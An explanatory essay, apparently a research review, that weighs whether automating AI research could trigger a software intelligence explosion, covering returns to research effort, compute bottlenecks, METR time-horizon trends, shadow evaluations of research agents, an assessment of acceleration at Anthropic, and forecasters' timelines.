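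After the initial jump, *r* determines whether progress accelerates or slows. The paper lets *r* start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. It also adds an exponent *p* for the weak effect of extra labor. At the median *p* of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes software progress only about 23% faster. Each doubling of software then takes 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but progress speeds up less above it and slows down less below it. With *p* at 0.3, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last at *r* = 1.2, compared with 11% less without *p*. At *r* = 0.7, it takes 9% more time, compared with 35% more.

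There must be a limit to what software can get out of a given number of chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations, about ten thousand times as many as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow large gains, and they think better data and better learning methods would allow many more. They put the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away, which they admit is largely guesswork. In their model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, it drops below one after a roughly seventyfold gain in training efficiency, which is about a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in factors of ten. Progress then begins to slow, though from a high speed.

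Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to more computing power. Since the model holds computing power fixed, software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress.

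Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average pace six times the recent one. If progress jumped once and then continued at a constant speed, Davidson and Houlden's range for the jump would give a 60% chance of at least that pace, and a 17% chance of the twentyfold pace needed for ten years of overall AI progress in one year. So someone can accept the headline figures without believing that the loop accelerates at all. Acceleration matters more to their estimate of a roughly 40% chance of three years of overall progress within four months, since a constant speed would give only a 21% chance.

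The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 60% estimate is conditional on full automation of AI research, so it isn't a forecast that an explosion will happen. It also assumes that nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers must test their ideas, and most tests in AI require chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. Automated researchers would have to share those chips, and Aschenbrenner considered this the most important constraint.

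How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number, *ρ*. If labor and computing power matter equally at the start and *ρ* is negative, unlimited labor with fixed chips multiplies research output by at most 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>. For *ρ* = −1 the limit is a factor of two, which would rule out anything like an explosion. For *ρ* = −0.2 it is 32, which agrees with the roughly thirtyfold limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A limit that high would prevent endless acceleration but would still leave room for six years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden assume *ρ* = 0, which gives no limit, although each extra researcher adds less than the last.

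Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by fitting two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One model implied that labor can readily replace computing power, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading experiments, implied that it can't. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show which side is right.

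Even without a firm ceiling, a fixed supply of chips would lower *r*. Past estimates come from years when laboratories were adding chips as well as people, so the progress shouldn't be attributed to people alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, then *r* for labor alone is about a third of the measured value, and the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's upward adjustments would raise it to about 1.8. Both corrections are reasonable, but neither rests on good measurements.

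Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new method lets researchers train a model with a tenth of the computation, they can run ten times as many experiments of that size on the same chips. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run begins, stop a failing run early, and choose experiments more carefully. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need few chips. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

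The reply about small experiments fails for any method that works only at large scale. Erdil thinks this is true of most important software innovations. If so, researchers need enough chips both to find them and to benefit from them. The best evidence for his view comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year, doesn't depend on scale. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for the growth in research staff, that rate would make *r* about 0.1.

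That figure is probably too pessimistic for a software explosion, which would start with the enormous number of chips companies own by then. Methods that need many chips would still be useful, and researchers may not have found all the ones that work at that scale. But they would no longer get the easy gains that appear each time hardware grows. Davidson and Houlden lowered *r* from 3 to 1.7 for this reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that innovations dependent on scale create a bottleneck, and adds that much apparent progress in algorithms may really come from better data. But it also finds that some earlier studies underestimated software progress, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely.

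Training time is a related problem, because a new model can take months to train and each round of improvement has to wait for training to finish. Eth and Davidson answer that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the AI. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed. The answer seems sound as long as efficiency keeps improving, but it fails if a shortage of chips has already stopped that improvement.

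### When part of the job stays human

So far the argument has assumed that AI can do all of AI research. If it can do only most of it, the rest may hold everything up. Suppose a project takes people 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of it. If AI does that part instantly, the other ten days still take ten days, and the project goes ten times faster. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, its part takes 4.5 days and the whole project 14.5, which is about seven times faster. In general, when AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people,

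speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

and no value of *s*, however large, can take it above 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Automating 90% of the work caps the speed-up at tenfold, 99% at a hundredfold and 99.9% at a thousandfold.

This assumes that nothing can replace the human part. Tadepalli gives a more general cap of 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>, where *σ* measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If *σ* is zero, automating 90% again gives a cap of ten. With his preferred value of 0.61, the cap rises to about 370, because a laboratory short of good human judgment could partly make up for it by testing many more ideas. But he takes 0.61 from a model of automation across the economy rather than from research laboratories, and a laboratory could approach the cap only with practically unlimited AI labor. The tenfold cap may therefore be too low, but nobody knows by how much.

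Either cap rises as AI takes over more of the work. Each extra nine of automation, counted the way Karpathy counts nines of reliability, multiplies the stricter cap by ten. Tadepalli estimates how fast this happens from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can do. The work left for people is the share of research made up of longer tasks. By his estimates, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. At the pace of recent years, one more nine would take about 11 months, or about two years if only software improved. Two years is also roughly Karpathy's pace for a nine of reliability at Tesla, but the measures are different and the match is a coincidence. Tadepalli's estimate assumes that tasks are hard for AI mainly because they are long, which may not be true of research judgment.

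Tadepalli's model yields two conditions for a software explosion. AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and become cheaper to run fast enough. Without the second, automation would only spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, which drew each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, and the model leaves out chips for experiments. The second condition was harder to meet in 80% of the simulations, so he considers the pace of efficiency gains the most useful thing to measure.

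Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would already sustain itself with today's partial automation if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. From what engineers report, they estimate that the figure is about 9%. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, the loop stood at about 0.6 and needed to reach one, though it appeared to be strengthening. They also think it could produce temporary spurts of growth. If AI greatly improved one part of a system, the parts it couldn't improve would come to make up most of the cost. And if the code that runs a model on its chips already achieves half the possible efficiency, perfect code would only make the model run twice as fast.

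### Whether a researcher's job is easier to automate

Erdil also objects to the argument's starting point. He thinks it treats research as writing code and interpreting results, when real jobs are full of details this description omits. He therefore doubts that AI research would be much easier to automate than other remote work. In April 2025, his median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

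AI laboratories do have some advantages over other employers. They can record every experiment, arrange the work to suit their AI much as companies arrange warehouses to suit robots, and spend far more on automating one job than most industries could. Automating only part of the job can also speed up their research. How far automation has already gone would partly show whether these advantages outweigh the messiness.

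If Erdil is right about the job, an explosion would start later but wouldn't necessarily be slow. Once AI could do all remote work, it could do AI research too, and the loop could begin. His view that the loop would then be weak depends on his separate arguments about chips and data. If he is right about those, the loop could fizzle out no matter how soon it began.

Erdil puts the chance of a software explosion within ten years at about 10%, but he defines it narrowly. Software progress would have to become ten times faster for at least a few months, while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. This excludes an explosion driven by the whole economy, in which AI automates most work and the proceeds pay for more chips. Erdil considers that quite plausible. He calls his arguments against a software explosion "not very strong" and thinks that if they failed, one would be about as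 likely as not. Together with the 10%, this implies that he sees roughly a one-in-five chance that they fail.

Erdil may disagree with Davidson and Houlden less than his 10% and their 60% suggest. They assume full automation, while his figure includes the chance that it doesn't happen within the decade. Suppose AI research has the same 30% chance of full automation by 2035 that Erdil gave for all remote work. Davidson and Houlden's range implies a 42% chance that the initial speed-up is at least tenfold. Multiplying the two gives about 13%, close to Erdil's 10%. He reaches his figure differently, since he expects shortages of chips and data to limit the speed-up. But later automation alone could explain most of the difference.

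### Where driving and robotics drop out

The skeptics' third premise was that an explosion must involve the kind of slow real-world work that held back cars and robots. In a software explosion, nobody has to drive millions of miles to test a change, collect movement data from a hundred homes or build a factory. Technicians must still replace broken equipment, but if the number of chips is fixed, that work doesn't grow as the software improves. The long delays in driving and robotics are therefore not evidence about *r* in this case. Whether the resulting AI would be good at anything besides AI research is a separate question.

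A version of the skeptics' point still applies to AI experiments. AI researchers sometimes have to train a very large model to find out whether a method works in it, just as engineers had to drive a car in San Francisco to find out whether it could cope there. If the most valuable methods work only at large scale, each test will use a large share of the laboratory's chips for weeks, and a million automated researchers will learn little faster than a thousand. Testing is limited here by the number of chips rather than by danger to the public. Better software can loosen that limit by reducing the computation each test needs, but researchers will still have to wait for the results.

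The speed-up could also be limited by whatever part of research is hardest for AI to learn. If judging which long projects to pursue makes up a tenth of the job and AI remains poor at it, the speed-up could stop near tenfold. Driving offers a relevant warning, since handling most situations well was not enough to remove the driver. But the comparison is limited, because a car that needed a person at the wheel was of little use as a taxi, whereas research that went ten times faster would be a very large change even if people still made some of the decisions.

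Finally, robots and factories matter again if *r* turns out to be below one. The software loop would then produce a burst of progress and slow down, and sustaining the pace would require manufacturing more chips.

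## How far AI research itself has been automated

How soon a software explosion could begin depends on how much of AI research AI can already do. By late 2026, AI agents could handle most of the engineering, often faster than skilled people. They were still poor at judging which ideas deserved more work and recognizing when an approach had failed. Even so, AI was probably speeding up overall progress at one leading company by a factor of somewhat less than two.

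### Tasks that a computer can score

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled people to do software and research tasks and times them. It then has each AI model attempt every task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

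Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as METR's original estimate of seven. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually matched or beat the people METR had tested. If that pace continues, time horizons will reach about 160 hours, a month of full-time work, by around September 2027.

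Long time horizons are hard to measure. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer ones. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The people it hires are also new to each project, so an experienced employee might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner. AI also does worse on messy work. In earlier METR tests, AI scored substantially lower when people judged the whole of its work than when a program checked the result.

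Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for acceleration across several measures of AI. The three measures that had accelerated mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can score. In one test, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such tasks too, but from a much lower level.

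### Research questions without a score

The most direct test of whether AI can do open-ended research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor led the work, and Narayanan was on the team. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had not yet been published, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote each paper had spent months on its question, and they graded the agent's answer as they would any submission. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

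One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional GPU credits, and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

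The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

Engineering didn't hold the agents back. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and produced finished documents, and a person had to fix only one bug in the software around them. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found a few minor results interesting and said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own.

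The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They began with the most ambitious idea, tried it on a small dataset, and dropped it when the result disappointed. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

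AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but they listed the serious ones alongside minor complaints. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which the agents had been told about.

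Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. They did not grade a paper on the same question by an unfamiliar human team, which would have shown how harshly they grade in general. The agents had six days for work that took people months, but this probably mattered less because the agents left time and money unused. Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have since come out, and the team plans larger tests with some of them. METR's November tasks are the closest thing so far to a later check.

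Some AI-written papers have passed blind review. In 2025 a system from the Japanese company Sakana submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. With some human help, a system from another company, Intology, wrote a paper that was accepted to the main program of a leading conference on natural language processing. Kirgis and colleagues give these successes little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and publicize only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

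AI companies don't necessarily need good papers, however. Much of their work consists of improving a measurable result, such as the speed of a training run, and agents already do this well. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents outperformed human experts at making small language models train faster. They also report OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They say they don't know how much progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research rather than from improving known measures. If most of it comes from improving known measures, agents could speed up AI development a great deal while still failing every shadow evaluation.

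### The speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic published the post *When AI Builds Itself* in June 2026. Its staff have informally reported that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own past research on how poorly people calibrate their answers to such surveys.

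METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews at the company and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

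The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a pace equal to about two years of earlier progress per year. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

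Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers go faster. A company's wording can also matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". From the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

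The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation of the public data in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. In 2024 nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough to have caused it.

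The explanation from nostalgebraist fits the index scores at least as well as METR's does. METR's guess deserves to be taken seriously because its researchers saw records that nostalgebraist did not, but their reasoning remains secret. The two explanations differ in what they predict for 2027. If Anthropic got a one-time gain from a new training method, its progress should continue at the new pace. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep accelerating.

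### Faster work and faster progress

A company whose researchers work ten times as fast does not make progress ten times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the Anthropic assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. For overall progress to be twice as fast, software would have to improve three times as fast as before, because its usual half and all of the extra progress would have to come from software. In general, for overall progress to be *g* times as fast, software must improve 2*g* − 1 times as fast.

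Better software takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labor. The table applies the same calculation to the range of speed-ups METR considered plausible, assuming AI causes all of the speed-up.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Researchers' labor |
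|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take 4 to 9 times as much research labor. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She compares the tenfold increase to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than having ten times the staff because large teams get in each other's way.

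Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement depends on assuming that labor and chips matter equally. Under that assumption, 12 times as much labor would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast. If labor had only a third of the weight, as its share of development costs would suggest, the result would be about 1.6. Both results are within METR's range, so the match is little evidence for either weight. But the calculation does show why a large gain on individual tasks can coexist with a modest gain in overall progress.

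In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling of the pace without a shortage of chips rules out the most restrictive views about compute, though a shortage could still limit progress later. If anything other than AI labor caused the acceleration, he argues, research effort must yield more progress than he had assumed, which would also strengthen the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research.

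### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on text it has never seen is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on code from its private codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline in loss should slow, because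 each further drop of the same size should need a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

Automated research is one possible cause of OpenAI's progress, but ordinary catching up is another. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas it had accumulated and then used chips it already had.

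The numbers are compatible with that story. Suppose pretraining made no progress for two of the four years up to February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.09 over the four years, so the normal pace would have been about 0.044 a year in the other two. Clearing a two-year backlog and adding nine months of progress at the normal pace would lower the loss by about 0.12, the same as nine months at the new rate. This rough calculation doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, but it shows that the jump could have happened without one.

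Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

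The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster while Epoch's general index and a similar one from METR stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The sevenfold figure describes one company's pretraining, and overall AI progress has not become seven times faster.

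### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps people write code and gradually becomes able to do research on its own. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

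Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. The shadow evaluations a year later closely fit these two researchers' prediction. The agents' hypotheses resembled the human authors' hypotheses, but the agents discarded them on flimsy evidence.

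Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some company researchers said that academics hadn't seen how fast things were moving. More skeptical participants replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both could be true, and the interviews can't show how common either view is, because the participants were not a random sample and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. One company researcher suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. Fourteen months later, public models had reached 27 hours, a little over half a doubling short.

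The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. They also forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would choose it without any human researchers over the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. As recently as August, the most aggressive of them gave only even odds of it happening before 2029.

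They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
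| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of them depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about itself. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the acceleration, several of the dates would move later together. The full model also gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues require it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

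The group's record is mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because these errors were in both directions, they justify a wider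 range of dates than 2027 alone, but not moving the new forecast earlier or later.

### What kind of gap remains

The long tail in driving consists of rare failures by a system that usually works, such as a car that handles thousands of junctions and then meets one it can't. Research agents do not fail like that on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs and their rerun with another model all failed for much the same reasons. An agent that produced publishable work 90% of the time would fail three times in a row only once in a thousand tries.

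Failures on easier tasks also follow a pattern. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Success evidently depended much more on the task than on luck. This looks more like a lack of particular skills than a small risk of accident that builds up over time.

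The missing skill in research is probably judgment about what evidence is worth collecting and when to give up on an idea. The agents were expected to fail, since questions that took people months are far beyond a 27-hour time horizon. But task length alone doesn't explain their failures, because both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They chose a poor plan on the first day, with plenty of time and money left, rather than losing track of a sound one several days later.

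Models may be acquiring skills they still lack. AI reviewers already recognized many of the flaws in the agents' papers, and if they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate.

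AI is closing the gap on tasks that computers can score, and this trend is well measured. There is no comparable trend for judgment, because nobody has given the same open-ended research questions to a series of models. Lifland and colleagues infer one from general AI progress, and in their model's median case, AI had already matched a typical researcher's judgment by September 2026. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations or with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, unless Anthropic's internal models were much better than the ones tested.

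Progress can speed up before AI acquires this judgment. People at Anthropic still choose the important projects, and AI does much of the work faster than they could. AI's lack of judgment is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that it will soon replace human researchers than to doubt that it already makes them faster.

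## Which earlier domain best predicts the automation of AI research

AI has improved quickly at research tasks that a computer can score, but nobody has a long enough record of its research judgment to extrapolate from. Forecasters who lack a trend usually rely on similar past cases, which they call a reference class. Choosing driving instead of software as the reference class can move a forecast of when AI research will be automated by most of a decade.

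### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR published the broadest comparison of domains in July 2025. It ran no new experiments. It took nine existing benchmarks for which it could find many leading models' scores and could estimate how long the tasks would take people. To turn scores into time horizons, it assumed that a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>)

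Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* measures how strongly task length predicts failure. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both *h* and *β*. For those, METR set *β* to 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, which means each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

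Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40. A model with a 20-minute time horizon should pass 65% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones, and so score 50%. A model with a 40-minute horizon should score 63%, so that 13-point gain means the time horizon has doubled.

Converting scores into time horizons doesn't work when length hardly affects difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that small decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which means little, so METR left video out of its main results.

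METR needed a different method for Tesla's driving software, which has no list of tasks to pass or fail. It used a website that collects owners' records of how far the car goes before the driver takes over. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, gave both kinds of road equal weight, and assumed that the risk of a takeover is constant. Under these assumptions, an average of one takeover per hour gives a time horizon of about 42 minutes.

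Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put computer use some two years behind. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months. Even so, METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

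Computer use is a warning against treating low ability as a sign of slow progress. In one computer-use test, a review of 550 failures found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models had often planned the right steps and then missed the button. But METR noted that poor clicking might not explain the models' equally short time horizons on another test, which gave them the page's underlying text.

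### How long a tenfold gain takes

A tenfold increase in the time horizon takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). The table shows how long that would take at several doubling rates. The last column shows how long the best public models would need to go from 27 hours, METR's figure for November 2026, to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Tenfold gain | 27 hours to 2,000 hours |
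|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Competition mathematics, 2025 estimate | 10 months | 19 months |
| 3.6 months | Software, November 2026 estimate | 12 months | 22 months |
| 4 months | Software since 2024, 2025 estimate | 13 months | 25 months |
| 7 months | Software since 2019, 2025 estimate | 23 months | 3.6 years |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving software, 2025 estimate | 5.5 years | 10 years |

The faster software rate has lasted longer than some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. METR reported in November 2026 that the rate was still tenfold a year.

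Driving's rate is much less certain. At 20 months per doubling, Tesla would need 5.5 years for each of Karpathy's nines, but his recollection of the company implies about two years. Owners' records could be biased in either direction. People may use the software only on roads it handles well, as METR points out, but they may also try it on harder roads as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but couldn't include it because Waymo did not publish the necessary data.

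### What METR could not compare

METR warned that the result from any single benchmark was noisy. Several benchmarks had no record of how long people take, so the researchers made their own estimates. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, getting 24 right, and estimated times for programming puzzles from his own preparation for job interviews.

Benchmarks also favor work that is easy for AI. They are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks. Researchers may also tend to build them where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in benchmarks.

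Driving was the only domain in which METR measured real use instead of a benchmark, and it was the slowest to improve. Some of the gap between 20 months and four may therefore come from the difference between tests and real work. METR said it didn't know whether real tasks were only harder by a constant factor or whether AI also improved at them more slowly. If AI improves more slowly at real AI research than at research benchmarks, the skeptics are still partly right, even though AI research doesn't involve the physical difficulties of driving.

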